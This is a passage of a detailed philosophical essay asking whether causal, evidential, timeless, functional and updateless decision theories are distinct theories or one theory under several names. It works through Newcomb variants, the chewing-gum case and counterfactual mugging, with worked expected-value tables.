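EDT's entry for the prisoner's dilemma is less open than TDT's. With the payoffs used earlier, an EDT agent cooperates if the probability that her opponent cooperates is more than 0.2 higher given that she cooperates than given that she defects. She may not know whether it is, but if she has records of many games between similar pairs of people, she can estimate the difference, and EDT specifies what to do with the estimate. Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that an agent should have complete "logical control" over exact copies, with control falling off sharply as similarity decreases. They ask how this would work but don't offer an answer.

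Every TDT verdict depends on supposing a different output, but this alone doesn't make every verdict uncertain. If nobody resembles the agent or is trying to predict her, the only arrow from her output leads to her act, and TDT gives the same answer as CDT does using the same diagram. The missing rule matters only when the answer depends on how much a partial resemblance counts.

But those are the cases in which TDT was supposed to be more useful than its rivals. CDT is unsettled mainly in bets about laws of nature and the distant past, and EDT in choices whose outcome the agent already knows. A theorist could leave such cases aside and still have most of what she wanted from either theory. A TDT theorist who leaves aside everyone who is only partly like the agent has little to say about voters, negotiators or human predictors. It doesn't help her that causal decision theorists are undecided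 about determinism, because they can still tell the half-similar player to defect.

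## The case that the theories are one theory under several names

If TDT were only another name for EDT or CDT, a TDT theorist could fill its gaps by borrowing the missing rule from the other theory. Theories that look different can have the same content. One person may total a table of expenses by rows and another by columns, but these aren't rival theories of the total, because the answers always match. By the same standard, two decision theories that can be written in one notation are one theory only if they also permit the same options, either always or under conditions that someone can state.

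### One formula, several suppositions

The simplest argument for a single theory starts from a formula in James Joyce's *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999). Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, sets it out alongside the earlier causal formulas. It also has the same form as EDT's formula. Let W stand for a possible world, a complete way things might be, and let V(W) be how much the agent values it. Then:

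EDT: value of A = Σ P(W | A) × V(W)

CDT (Joyce): value of A = Σ P^A(W) × V(W)

P^A(W) is how likely world W would be if the agent were to do A. Evidential and causal decision theory both multiply the value of each world by a probability and add up the results, and they differ only in which probability they use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on CDT similarly describes the probabilities as depending on the option, with causal decision theorists taking this dependence to be causal rather than merely evidential.

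Joyce, like the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel before him, obtains P^A by a method called imaging. An agent who conditions on an act deletes the worlds in which she does something else and scales up the rest. An agent who images on it moves the probability of each deleted world to the world that would have been actual if she had done the act. Suppose that someone facing the 99% Newcomb predictor thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both, and that she now considers taking one:

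| World | Before supposing anything | Conditioning on one box | Imaging, contents of the box fixed | Imaging, predictor's success fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box, full | 49.5% | 99% | 50% | 99% |
| One box, empty | 0.5% | 1% | 50% | 1% |
| Both boxes, full | 0.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both boxes, empty | 49.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The EDT agent conditions on her choice, and one-boxing is worth $990,000 to her. The CDT agent images on her choice while holding the contents of the box fixed, which makes one-boxing worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. The last column gives TDT's figures for a predictor whose forecast follows the agent's output 99% of the time. The TDT agent holds fixed whether the predictor succeeds. In a world where the predictor correctly foresaw two-boxing, it would have correctly foreseen one-boxing if she had one-boxed, so one-boxing is again worth $990,000.

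All three theories therefore fit one formula. Someone could reserve the name "decision theory" for the formula and treat the rest as a disagreement about probabilities. Two doctors can disagree about how likely a drug is to cause side effects and still follow the same theory of choice.

But the doctors disagree because they have different evidence or weigh it differently, and a large enough trial would lead them to agree. The three agents in the table start with the same probability for every world. They agree that the predictor is right 99% of the time, and further observations of her would only confirm it. They assign different probabilities when they suppose an act, and the formula doesn't specify how to do that.

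The formula also admits theories that nobody would identify with CDT, because it requires only that the supposed act be certain and that the probabilities add up to one. For example, an optimist might move all the probability to the best world in which she performs the act she is considering. She would value buying a $1 ticket in a million-dollar lottery at $999,999, and so would spend her savings on tickets. Her theory has Joyce's form, so if sharing that form made theories identical, her theory would be CDT.

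In the 2010 paper, Yudkowsky denied that the older dispute between CDT and EDT was merely verbal. He wrote that the two camps choose differently in Newcomb's problem because they use different algorithms, with EDT selecting acts that would be good news and CDT selecting acts with good physical effects. He also described the camps as having different mathematical frameworks, which is too strong, since Joyce's formula can express both theories in one framework. His point about algorithms still holds, because conditioning and imaging are different calculations on the same beliefs.

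### Another reading of "would"

Schwarz makes a more specific proposal in the referee report he published as *On Functional Decision Theory*. For much of their paper, Yudkowsky and Soares seem to define the value of an act by what would happen if the agent chose it, as Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper, Sobel and Joyce do. If Yudkowsky and Soares mean this, Schwarz writes, they should present FDT as a special case of CDT, with an unusual view about what would happen. He adds that "causal" would then be a poor label, since the conditionals would no longer track causal dependence, and he credits the philosopher John Collins with essentially the same point.

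The philosopher Terry Horgan pointed out that ordinary English gives the unusual view some support. Gallow illustrates this with a perfect predictor and someone who has taken both boxes and left with $1,000. We can say that if she had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it and she would have received $1,000,000, or that if she had taken one box, the forecast would still have been "both boxes" and she would have received nothing. Many people can hear both as true. Philosophers call the first a backtracking conditional, because it involves reasoning back from the supposed act to whatever must have led to it. An agent who uses backtracking conditionals in Gibbard and Harper's formula takes one box.

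Gallow doesn't count such an agent as a causal decision theorist. In a causal theory, he says, the conditionals must hold fixed everything except the choice and what it causally influences, which rules out the backtracking reading. If "CDT" were widened to cover both readings, it would apply to two agents with the same beliefs, one of whom takes one box while the other takes both.

Backtracking also allows inferences that TDT rules out. An agent who backtracks in the chewing-gum case thinks that if she didn't chew, it would probably be because she lacked the gene, so she avoids gum. A TDT agent reasons from her act back to her computation, and from there to the predictor's forecast, but never back to the gene. That limit comes from Yudkowsky's diagrams, not from any ordinary reading of "would".

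Schwarz himself thinks the identification fails, partly because of what English conditionals mean. Suppose the opaque box is empty and the predictor has sometimes been wrong. If someone asks what would happen if the agent took only that box, the natural answer is that she would get an empty box. The backtracking answer becomes less natural as the predictor becomes less reliable. One-boxers' past winnings have no bearing on what the English sentence means.

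His stronger argument comes from blackmail. Say that a blackmailer foresees the agent's response with 99% accuracy and makes a demand only if she expects payment. Paying costs $10,000, and exposure costs $100,000. An FDT agent compares two suppositions about her decision function:

Output "refuse": 0.01 × (−$100,000) = −$1,000

Output "pay": 0.99 × (−$10,000) = −$9,900

So she refuses. But if we suppose that her function returns "refuse", there is a 99% chance that nobody makes a demand, so most of the value of refusing comes from worlds in which she gets no demand and therefore doesn't refuse one. This can't happen in Joyce's formula, where supposing an act makes it certain. If the agent considers only worlds in which she receives a demand and refuses it, refusing costs her $100,000. Schwarz doubts that Joyce's representation theorem carries over to FDT, because the theorem also assumes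 that supposing an act makes it certain.

How far this argument applies to TDT depends on the question the hitchhiker case left open. If a TDT agent holds fixed that she has received a demand, she refuses in every world where her output is "refuse", so Schwarz's argument doesn't apply to her, but she then prefers to pay. If she lets the demand vary with her output, she reasons like the FDT agent. The issue doesn't arise in the standard Newcomb problem, because she faces the two boxes whatever the forecast was.

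Schwarz recommends that Yudkowsky and Soares drop their claims about what would happen if the agent acted differently, and say instead that an agent evaluates an act by supposing that FDT outputs it. This change would make FDT clearer, and it would also remove the wording that made FDT look like a version of CDT.

### Whether causal theorists should take one box

In a 2011 article subtitled "Why Causal Decision Theorists Should One-Box", Wolfgang Spohn defends one-boxing within causal decision theory without changing what "would" means. According to Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Spohn endorses the suggestion that everyone should bind themselves to one-boxing in advance, even if they don't know whether they will ever meet a predictor like the one in Newcomb's Problem.

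An agent who binds herself in this sense does more than make a resolution, because she turns her future self into something like an automaton that carries out the plan without reconsidering it. If she does this before the predictor makes her forecast, the binding causes the million to be there, so it is a good choice by causal standards. When the time comes she takes one box, but on Schwarz's account she doesn't decide to, because she no longer makes decisions.

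Schwarz then describes how one might move from binding to a new theory. If an agent may blindly carry out a good plan, perhaps it may also choose deliberately, by asking what agents who do well are disposed to do. He places FDT in the resulting family of theories, along with Justin Fisher's "disposition-based decision theory" and the "cohesive expected utility theory" that Christopher Meacham considered.

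He tests this line of thought with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. The agent again faces a transparent box with $1,000 and an opaque one. This time a demon has tried to predict what she would do in the original Newcomb problem, and has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicted that she would take both boxes. Everyone should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, but only people disposed to take both in the original problem find the million there.

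If the demon and the original predictor are both right 99% of the time, the averages are:

| | Disposed to one-box in Newcomb's problem | Disposed to two-box in Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Newcomb's Revenge | $11,000 | $991,000 |

Binding oneself to one-boxing gains $979,000 in the original problem and loses $980,000 in the revenge problem. It therefore pays only if the original is at least slightly more likely. Schwarz sees no reason to think either is more likely without further information about the world.

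A commenter under Schwarz's post replies that people constantly meet versions of the original problem, since others often judge a person's character to decide whether to trust her, whereas vengeful demons are rare. That is a good reason to become trustworthy. Schwarz answers that real people also care about integrity, reputation and each other, so a case that looks like Newcomb's problem if we count only money may not be one if we count everything they value.

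Even if the commenter is right about the frequencies, the argument supports using causal reasoning to choose what kind of agent to become. A CDT agent who did not bind herself beforehand still takes both boxes. CDT therefore recommends the same early act as Yudkowsky's theory, but a different choice once she faces the boxes.

### How self-knowledge brings CDT and EDT together

The most serious arguments that the theories are the same concern CDT and EDT, and the oldest is the tickle defence. In the chewing-gum case, the EDT agent avoided gum because chewing raised her probability of having the gene from 10% to 90%. Defenders of EDT answer that a gene can make people chew only by making them want to, and that a person can notice what she wants.

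Suppose that 90% of people who feel an urge to chew carry the gene, against 10% of people who don't feel it, and that everyone in the studies followed their urges. This produces the figures used earlier. It also explains why the non-chewers did so well, because they were the people without the urge. An agent who feels the urge gives the gene a probability of 90% whether or not she chews. She therefore faces the same risks as the TDT agent with a strong urge, which are 80.9% if she chews and 90.2% if she doesn't.

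An EDT agent who knows about her urge therefore chews gum, as CDT and TDT agents do. She also chews if she doesn't feel the urge, because her risk is then 16.1% with gum and 19.8% without.

The defence assumes that the gene works only through something she can detect. If it also affects how she weighs reasons, she will learn something from her decision that she didn't learn from the urge. A small effect of this kind doesn't change what she should do. If choosing to chew leaves her estimate that she has the gene at 90%, she should still chew as long as choosing to abstain wouldn't bring it below about 79%. If she knows herself so poorly that abstaining would lower it further, she abstains, and evidential and causal decision theory disagree again.

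Yudkowsky notes that proponents of the tickle defence expect it to lead EDT agents to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor relied on an inclination that the agent can notice in herself, she can infer from it what is probably in the opaque box. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about what is in that box, so she expects $1,000 more from taking both.

Demski turned this idea into a theorem in *Mixed Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT*. He objects that people comparing the theories tend to give the CDT agent a causal diagram and the EDT agent a table of probabilities without checking that the two are consistent. He gives both agents the same diagram. The CDT agent cuts the arrows into her act and the EDT agent doesn't, so they can disagree only if the act is evidence about one of its causes that the agent hasn't observed.

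*What is causality to an evidential decision theorist* similarly argues that an EDT theorist can regard the statistical relationships that a causal diagram implies as everything about causality that matters for decisions. If she conditions on all the inputs to her decision, she learns nothing more from her act about what lies upstream of it, so cutting the arrows into it would change nothing.

Nobody observes all the causes of her own decisions. Demski's theorem asks for less. His agents choose a mixed strategy, which gives each act a probability, such as "take one box 99% of the time". He assumes that:

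1. The agent gives an act more than some tiny probability only if the act has the highest expected utility according to her theory.
2. Every act keeps at least that tiny probability, so that EDT's conditional probabilities are always defined.
3. The agent knows which mixed strategy she will select when she evaluates the acts.
4. Nothing influences the act except the mixed strategy.

Under these conditions CDT and EDT permit the same mixed strategies, because once the agent knows her strategy, the act it happens to produce is no evidence about anything that led her to adopt it.

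The theorem implies that EDT and CDT agents adopt the same strategy in Newcomb's problem. Suppose an EDT agent knows that she will take one box 99% of the time, and that the predictor has based the forecast on this strategy. As in Jeffrey's test of ratifiability, the opaque box is then equally likely to be full whichever act she performs. Taking both boxes is therefore worth $1,000 more, so her strategy violates the first condition. The only stable strategy, for her and for a CDT agent, is to take both boxes as often as the rules allow. Both agents also defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

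This equivalence is real, but it depends heavily on how Demski sets up the choice. His agents calculate the expected utility of acts while knowing their strategy. An EDT agent who instead compared whole strategies could prefer one of mostly taking one box, because that strategy would be evidence of a favorable forecast. Demski acknowledges that this would invalidate his conclusion, but he argues that an agent who already knows her strategy can't sensibly condition on having chosen another. He also extends the result to agents who know their strategies only approximately.

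Demski calls his proofs versions of the tickle defence and doesn't claim that they are new to philosophers. He says philosophers know that the theories agree for agents with ideal self-knowledge, but still distinguish them because a theory of rationality should also cover agents without it. He suspects that advanced AI systems will have it. But in a note added at the top of the post, he says he has become much less optimistic about its general direction. His framework can't represent XOR Blackmail, a case in which an agent receives a letter demanding money only if her house has termites or she will pay, but not both. He regards this case as a counterexample to the spirit of the post.

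Even where the theorem holds, it doesn't bring TDT into the merged theory. A TDT agent who is certain that she will output "one box" still changes the node from which the forecast follows when she supposes the other output, so she finds that two-boxing goes with an empty box. In Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent who comes to know her own strategy therefore moves closer to CDT and further from TDT.

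### A causal theory that turns out to be evidential

Mohajeri (2023), in *Conditional causal decision theory reduces to evidential decision theory*, found a convergence in the other direction, from a causal theory to an evidential one. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington proposed the causal theory in 2011, partly in response to Andy Egan's apparent counterexamples to CDT. She wanted a theory that handles those cases and still recommends smoking when a gene explains the link between smoking and cancer. Several philosophers had accepted hers as a version of CDT that does both.

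As Mohajeri reconstructs the theory, the agent weights each possible consequence C by the probability, given that she does A, that A causally influences C:

Edgington: value of A = Σ P(A causally influences C | A) × V(C)

Mohajeri tests it with an example in which 60% of smokers and 20% of those who quit get cancer. A short life with the joy of smoking is worth 1, a long life with it 11, a short life without it 0 and a long life without it 10. If smoking causes cancer, Edgington's theory gives these values:

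Smoke: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 11 = 5

Quit: 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8

Now suppose that a gene causes both smoking and cancer, and that smoking itself is harmless. A classic CDT agent uses the same probability of cancer for both options, so it rates smoking higher by 1. Edgington expected her theory to agree, but the consequences are compound. One is a short life with the joy of smoking, and smoking causes the joy. By Mohajeri's reasoning, smoking therefore has some causal influence on the whole consequence whenever that consequence occurs, so the weights are still 0.6 and 0.4. The values are still 5 and 8, and the agent quits, as an EDT agent would.

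Edgington calculated values of 11 for smoking and 0 for quitting by asking only whether smoking shortens life and whether quitting lengthens it. Mohajeri objects that this choice of questions is arbitrary. If one asks instead whether smoking causes the joy, the same method gives smoking a value of 1, and if one asks whether quitting shortens life, it gives quitting a value of 10. Mohajeri reports that Edgington agreed in correspondence that her calculation wasn't a proper way of averaging the values, and said she hoped there was one.

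One of the two versions of the general proof uses the same principle as the example, that an act which causes part of a compound consequence influences the whole. A reader could reasonably reject this principle, because it implies that opening an umbrella in a storm causally influences the compound event of its raining while the umbrella is open.

The other version doesn't need that principle. If the agent does A and A brings about C, then C happens. So Edgington's weight for C, which is the probability, given A, that A brings about C, can't exceed EDT's weight, which is the probability of C given A. EDT's weights add up to one over all the consequences. Edgington's must also add up to one to give an average, so none of them can be smaller than EDT's, and the two sets of weights must be equal.

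If Mohajeri has read Edgington correctly, these two theories have the same content under different names. But the result does not extend to the classic versions of CDT. Gibbard and Harper use the probability of a conditional, and Lewis uses the probability of a dependency hypothesis, without first conditioning on the act. Edgington conditioned on the act first, which brought in the evidence that causal decision theorists had tried to keep out.

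### Conditioning on one's own output

A similar step turns TDT into EDT. Replace the surgery on the output node with ordinary conditional probability, and keep everything else the same:

TDT, with conditioning: E(V | Output = a, Obs = x)

EDT: E(V | Act = a, Obs = x)

If the agent is certain that she will act on her output, "Output = a" and "Act = a" are true in the same worlds among those she considers possible, so the formulas give the same value whichever one she conditions on. In FDT the agent doesn't condition on her observation x, so replacing "Output = a" with "Act = a" produces an updateless form of EDT.

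Bentham's Bulldog presented this as an objection because it removes what was supposed to distinguish FDT, but Wei Dai prefers to condition on statements about what one's program outputs. Someone who shares his preference and calls the result FDT is using a second name for updateless EDT. The theory that Yudkowsky and Soares wrote down is different from updateless EDT, because their formula contains surgery.

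Bentham's Bulldog also defends a principle that favours conditioning. If two methods of prediction always give the same forecast, he argues, it shouldn't matter to the agent which of them the predictor used. He imagines that both methods send a signal and that whichever arrives first determines how much money goes into the box. The order can't matter if the signals always match. EDT satisfies this principle because its recommendations depend only on how the forecast correlates with the act. A TDT theorist can reply that the methods might agree in every actual case and still depend on different things. If the agent's output were different and her genes were the same, a simulation would return a different forecast, but a genetic test would not. TDT and EDT theorists disagree about whether such a difference should matter, so the principle can't settle their dispute.

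The obvious objection to conditioning is that it makes the agent avoid gum in the chewing-gum case, because the output "chew" is as strong a sign of the gene as chewing is. The tickle defence can answer this objection. Suppose an EDT agent has noticed her inclinations but hasn't yet worked out what she will decide. She has already learned all she can about the gene from her urge, so she chews. In Newcomb's problem, she can't learn from her urges what a full simulation of her reasoning returned, so her choice is still evidence about the simulation, and she takes one box. Yudkowsky designed TDT to give both of these answers.

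This is probably the best case for saying that TDT is EDT under another name. It works only for an agent with the right amount of self-knowledge:

| What the agent knows about herself | EDT, chewing gum | EDT, simulating predictor | TDT in both problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | Avoid gum | One box | Chew gum, one box |
| Her inclinations | Chew gum | One box | Chew gum, one box |
| Her inclinations and her final strategy | Chew gum | Both boxes | Chew gum, one box |

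In the middle row, EDT and TDT also agree when the predictor uses a genetic test, provided the gene produces a leaning the agent can notice. If she notices the leaning and concludes that the box is 99% likely to be full, the expected value of one-boxing is $990,000 and that of two-boxing is $991,000, so EDT recommends taking both boxes, as TDT does. If the gene affects her choice in a way she can't notice, EDT recommends taking one box and TDT still recommends taking both.

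An EDT agent's verdict can therefore change when she learns something about herself, even though nothing about the boxes or the predictor has changed, while a TDT agent's verdict stays the same. The two theories are different because they agree only while the agent is partly ignorant of herself. Human beings are usually in that position, so for them the theories may agree more often than the literature suggests.

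The word "updateless" also marks a real difference. When Schwarz taught Newcomb's problem, he found that few of the students who took one box were reasoning as EDT theorists. Many of the one-boxers agreed, after some discussion, that their argument also supported taking one box when both boxes are transparent, whereas an EDT agent who can see the money takes both.

### What causal theorists call their theory

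The claim that several theories are one has much better support for causal decision theories. By 1981, several formulas for CDT were in circulation. In the article that introduced dependency hypotheses, Lewis wrote that the situation was "not the chaos of disparate approaches that it might seem". He thought his disagreements with his colleagues were small compared with what they had in common.

Gallow gathers the proofs of this and states what each one assumes. The formulas differ in how much must be settled about acts the agent doesn't perform. Suppose someone offers her a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. Stalnaker's version and Gibbard and Harper's both require a fact about how the coin would land if she took the bet. Without one, "she would lose $99" and "she would lose $100" both have a probability of zero, so the bet is worth $0 and is permissible, although it is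 certain to lose money. Lewis's version requires only a fact about the chances. If each result has a chance of one half, the bet is worth −$99.50.

Joyce's version requires even less. He says the facts don't make it reasonable to assign any particular chance that a child the reader never had would have become a dentist. Lewis's formula can't be applied in such a case, but Joyce's can, because it only requires the agent to have suitable probabilities for what would happen.

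The three formulas give each act the same value if there is a fact about every outcome and we make some standard assumptions about how to describe outcomes. If there are facts only about chances, Lewis's and Joyce's formulas still agree, provided the agent's probabilities follow the chances and she has no special information about the future.

Brian Skyrms, another of the theory's founders, listed the factors outside the agent's influence instead of conditionals. An act's value is the same on his version if his list only divides Lewis's hypotheses more finely and each item, together with an act, still determines the chances. Suppose one of Lewis's hypotheses, K, divides into k₁ and k₂. The act has the same value under each part as under K, and the probabilities of the parts add up to the probability of K, so the total stays the same.

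Brian Hedden argued in 2023 that "counterfactual decision theory" is different from causal decision theory (CDT) proper, and better. He offers three cases to distinguish the two. Gallow replies that Hedden's preferred theory is the version of CDT that Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper had proposed.

In one case, the agent wants a window broken, and someone else has already thrown a rock that will break it. Throwing her own rock would take some effort, and it would knock the other rock away and break the window instead. Her throw would cause the breakage, so Hedden thinks that a theory which is really about causing good results should count this in favour of throwing. But on every existing version of causal decision theory, she should not throw. Gallow answers that "causal" in the theory's name refers to influence over whether something happens. The window will break whatever she does, so she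 has no influence over whether it breaks, even though her throw would be the cause.

Another case concerns acts that the agent values for their own sake. She would like to go for a walk before dinner, and she hopes that the dessert, which is already made, is cake and not jello. Walking doesn't cause itself, so Hedden suspects that a causal theory would ignore its value. But in Lewis's formula the agent values the act and the state together, so the walk's value counts. If a walk and cake are each worth 2 and she thinks cake is as likely as jello, walking is worth ½ × 4 + ½ × 2 = 3, and staying at home is worth ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1.

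The last case is similar to Ahmed's bets. Let Q be the proposition that the initial state of the universe and the laws of nature, whatever they are, together entail that the agent takes bet A. The agent is almost certain that the laws are deterministic.

| | Q is true | Q is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Win $1 | Lose $10 |
| Bet B | Win $10 | Lose $1 |

Hedden argues that a causal theorist must prefer B, since Q is outside her control and B pays more whether Q is true or false, but that a counterfactual theorist will take A. Gallow points out that she can't take B while Q is true, so that comparison includes an impossible outcome. The right answer depends on what would have been different if she had chosen differently. If the distant past would have been very slightly different, taking A would make Q true, and she should take A. If there would instead have been a small breach of the laws,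 B is worth −$1 and A is worth 11p − 10 dollars, where p is her probability of taking A, so A is better only if p is above 9/11. In both cases, Hedden's theory and Lewis's give the same advice, as long as they use the same conditionals.

Part of this dispute is openly about terminology. Hedden says his only objection to Joyce is that Joyce shouldn't call himself a causal decision theorist. Gallow explains the older name, "causal decision theory", partly by saying that Lewis, Skyrms and Joyce wanted to keep people with different accounts of causation in one camp, and a name that mentioned counterfactuals would have favoured one account.

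Gallow allows that one disagreement remains. Hedden doubts that there are facts about the chances of an outcome when there is no fact about which outcome would occur. Skyrms relied on such facts about chances, and Lewis accepted them with misgivings. For choices like the one about Joyce's imaginary child, a causal decision theorist still has to decide which formula to use.

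## The case that the theories differ in substance

Causal decision theorists can treat Lewis's, Skyrms's and Joyce's formulas as one theory because the formulas seldom give different advice. The same standard can show that theories are distinct. In *Comparison of decision theories (with a focus on logical-counterfactual decision theories)*, LessWrong contributor riceissa (2019) uses it as a test: if two decision theories really differ, they should give different answers in some decision problem. After reading a good deal about timeless, functional and updateless decision theory, riceissa still couldn't name a problem in which timeless and functional decision theory give different answers.

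Newcomb's problem separates CDT from EDT in their textbook forms, and the chewing-gum case separates EDT from TDT for an agent who knows nothing relevant about herself. Neither separates TDT from FDT. Three more problems extend the comparison.

### A million dollars in plain view

In the transparent Newcomb problem, the agent sees the money before she chooses. Yudkowsky takes the case from Gibbard and Harper, who meant it as an objection to one-boxing. In their version, each subject opens the first box, sees what it holds, and then decides whether to take $1,000 from the second. Of a million subjects, 10,000 find $1,000,000 in the first box, and only 100 of those also take the $1,000. The other 9,900 explain that a person who would take it wouldn't have become a millionaire, which Gibbard and Harper thought absurd.

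CDT and EDT agree here. An agent who can see the million knows it is there whichever option she picks, so she compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and takes the extra thousand. The predictor's accuracy no longer matters to an EDT agent, because she has already seen what is in the box and her choice gives her no further evidence about it.

An FDT agent doesn't rule out the worlds in which she would have found the box empty. Suppose the predictor fills the box only if she forecasts that the agent would leave the thousand on seeing a full box. Suppose also that this forecast is right 99% of the time, and that the agent takes the thousand whenever the first box is empty. The FDT agent then compares two outputs for the case where she sees the million:

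Leave the thousand: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

Take the thousand: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So she leaves it, and a UDT agent does the same. Schwarz calls FDT's recommendation in this problem "insane". Whether or not he is right, neither CDT nor EDT makes that recommendation, so FDT is not just another name for either of them.

TDT's verdict depends on whether the agent holds fixed what she has seen, a question also left open in Parfit's hitchhiker. If she does, she takes the thousand, but if she lets the contents of the box change with her output, she leaves the thousand. A theory is reflectively consistent if its followers never wish they had a different decision algorithm, and Yudkowsky writes that followers of any such theory would pass up the thousand. He wanted TDT to be reflectively consistent, so he probably intended the second reading, but he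 doesn't apply TDT to the case in that discussion.

### Paying after the coin has landed

The coin-toss case in which Yudkowsky disliked TDT's answer is usually called counterfactual mugging. In a version with smaller stakes, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, she pays the agent $10,000, but only if she predicted that the agent would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails.

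Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the toss, paying costs $100 and brings no benefit.

CDT, EDT and TDT agents take the result of the toss into account before they choose, so they refuse. FDT and UDT agents evaluate the response to tails without first ruling out heads, so they pay. riceissa uses this problem to distinguish TDT from its successors.

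This result is harder to dispute than TDT's verdict in transparent Newcomb. There, the contents of a box may depend on the agent's output, so one can argue about whether she should hold them fixed. But the coin doesn't depend on her output, so it stays on tails on any reading of Yudkowsky's formula. The result also doesn't depend on how TDT treats partial resemblance, since the predictor can be as accurate as one likes.

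The case also lies outside the class of problems for which Yudkowsky built TDT. He called these problems "decision-determined", because their payoffs may depend on what sort of decision the agent makes as well as on what she has already done. His definition covers only decisions she definitely faces at some point. If the coin lands heads, her payoff depends on what she would have decided after tails, and she never faces that decision. TDT could therefore give the best answer to every problem in his class and still differ from FDT.

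Soares and Fallenstein treat logical counterfactuals and policy selection as two separate insights. TDT uses only the first.

Demski's looser usage, on which FDT has a version that updates, doesn't remove the difference. The two procedures would still recommend different actions to the same person, even if he called them both versions of FDT, one that refuses to pay and one that pays.

### Two predictors who never disagree

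The third problem compares two ways of making the same forecast. Bentham's Bulldog proposed it as an objection to FDT. In his version, the simulation's mistakes followed the agent's gene so closely that her output made no difference to either forecast. The problem works better if the simulation makes no mistakes.

Suppose an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one holding $1,000. Whichever of two predictors is on duty puts $3,000 in the opaque box if she expects the agent to take only that box. One predictor reads a gene that half the population carries, and the other runs an exact simulation of the agent. Everyone tested so far who had the gene took both boxes, and everyone who lacked it took only the opaque one. The two predictors have never disagreed. The agent knows all this but doesn't know whether she has the gene and can't detect its influence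 on her.

A single diagram represents both predictors. An arrow runs from the gene to the output of the agent's reasoning, and another runs from the gene to the gene reader's forecast. From the output, one arrow runs to her act and another to the simulation. An EDT agent conditions on her act, a CDT agent performs surgery on her act, and a TDT or FDT agent performs surgery on her output. Their expected values are:

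| | Gene reader: one box | Gene reader: both boxes | Simulator: one box | Simulator: both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | $3,000 | $1,000 | $3,000 | $1,000 |
| CDT | $1,500 | $2,500 | $1,500 | $2,500 |
| TDT and FDT | $1,500 | $2,500 | $3,000 | $1,000 |

The EDT agent takes one-boxing as a sure sign that the opaque box is full, whoever filled it. The CDT agent thinks the box is 50% likely to be full whatever she does. The TDT agent agrees with the CDT agent about the gene reader, because a different output wouldn't change her genes, but she thinks a different output would change what the simulation returned.

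Anyone who accepts Bentham's Bulldog's principle that the method of prediction shouldn't matter here has a reason to prefer EDT to TDT. That reason depends on the two theories giving different advice.

Suppose many TDT agents play against the gene reader, and half of them have the gene. They all take both boxes, so those without the gene leave with $4,000, and the gene reader is wrong about all of those without it. The simulator would predict every agent's choice correctly. An EDT agent who learned that the gene didn't predict the choices of people like her would stop treating her choice as a sign of whether she had it, and she too would take both boxes from the gene reader. EDT's verdict in the table therefore requires the correlation to hold for people like the agent, whereas TDT's verdict doesn't.

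### Five theories compared

In the table below, every predictor except the gene reader runs an exact simulation, and any errors are random, so no verdict depends on how much a partial resemblance counts. "FDT" means the formula published in 2017. "Disputed" means that the verdict changes under some proposed reading or version of the theory.

| Problem | CDT | EDT | TDT | FDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
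| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes | One box (disputed) | One box | One box | One box |
| Chewing gum | Chew | Avoid (disputed) | Chew | Chew | Disputed |
| Transparent Newcomb, million in view | Take the thousand | Take the thousand | Disputed | Leave it | Leave it |
| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
| Matched predictors: gene reader | Both boxes | One box (disputed) | Both boxes | Both boxes | Disputed |
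| Matched predictors: simulator | Both boxes | One box (disputed) | One box | One box | One box |

The disputes about EDT all concern self-knowledge, since the tickle defence and Jeffrey's ratification procedure can reverse EDT's verdicts, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge. The disputes about UDT concern its supposition rule. A UDT agent avoids gum if she conditions on her output, as Wei Dai prefers, but chews it if she performs surgery on her output.

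With the disputed verdicts in view, one can look for the safest problem to separate each pair:

| Theories | Problem | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| CDT and EDT | Newcomb's problem, if the agent doesn't know her final strategy | CDT both boxes, EDT one |
| CDT and any of TDT, FDT or UDT | Newcomb's problem | CDT both boxes, the others one |
| EDT and TDT | Gene reader, if the agent can't detect the gene's influence | EDT one box, TDT both |
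| EDT and either FDT or UDT | Counterfactual mugging | EDT refuses, the others pay |
| TDT and either FDT or UDT | Counterfactual mugging | TDT refuses, the others pay |
| FDT and UDT | Gene reader, if the UDT agent conditions on her output | FDT both boxes, UDT one |

riceissa separates EDT from all three newer theories with Parfit's hitchhiker. An EDT agent who is already safe in town refuses to pay the driver, and riceissa has the others paying. But a TDT agent pays only if she lets her rescue vary with her output, so the gene reader is a safer test for that pair. It doesn't work for an EDT agent who has noticed the gene's influence and knows her final strategy, but Newcomb's problem does, because she takes both boxes and a TDT agent takes one.

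FDT and UDT are the hardest pair to separate. A LessWrong post, *Let's Discuss Functional Decision Theory*, asks for the simplest problem in which they give different results. riceissa knows of none, provided both theories are used to choose the same kind of thing, either single acts or whole policies.

Choosing policies instead of acts does make a difference. riceissa illustrates this with a problem that Dai devised, in which two copies of an agent receive different numbers and succeed only if one answers "A" and the other "B". An agent who chooses act by act has no reason to answer "A" for one number rather than the other, so both copies may answer "A". An agent who chooses a policy can pick "A if I am number 1, B if I am number 2". But FDT and UDT each come in both forms, so this problem distinguishes versions of each theory, not the theories themselves.

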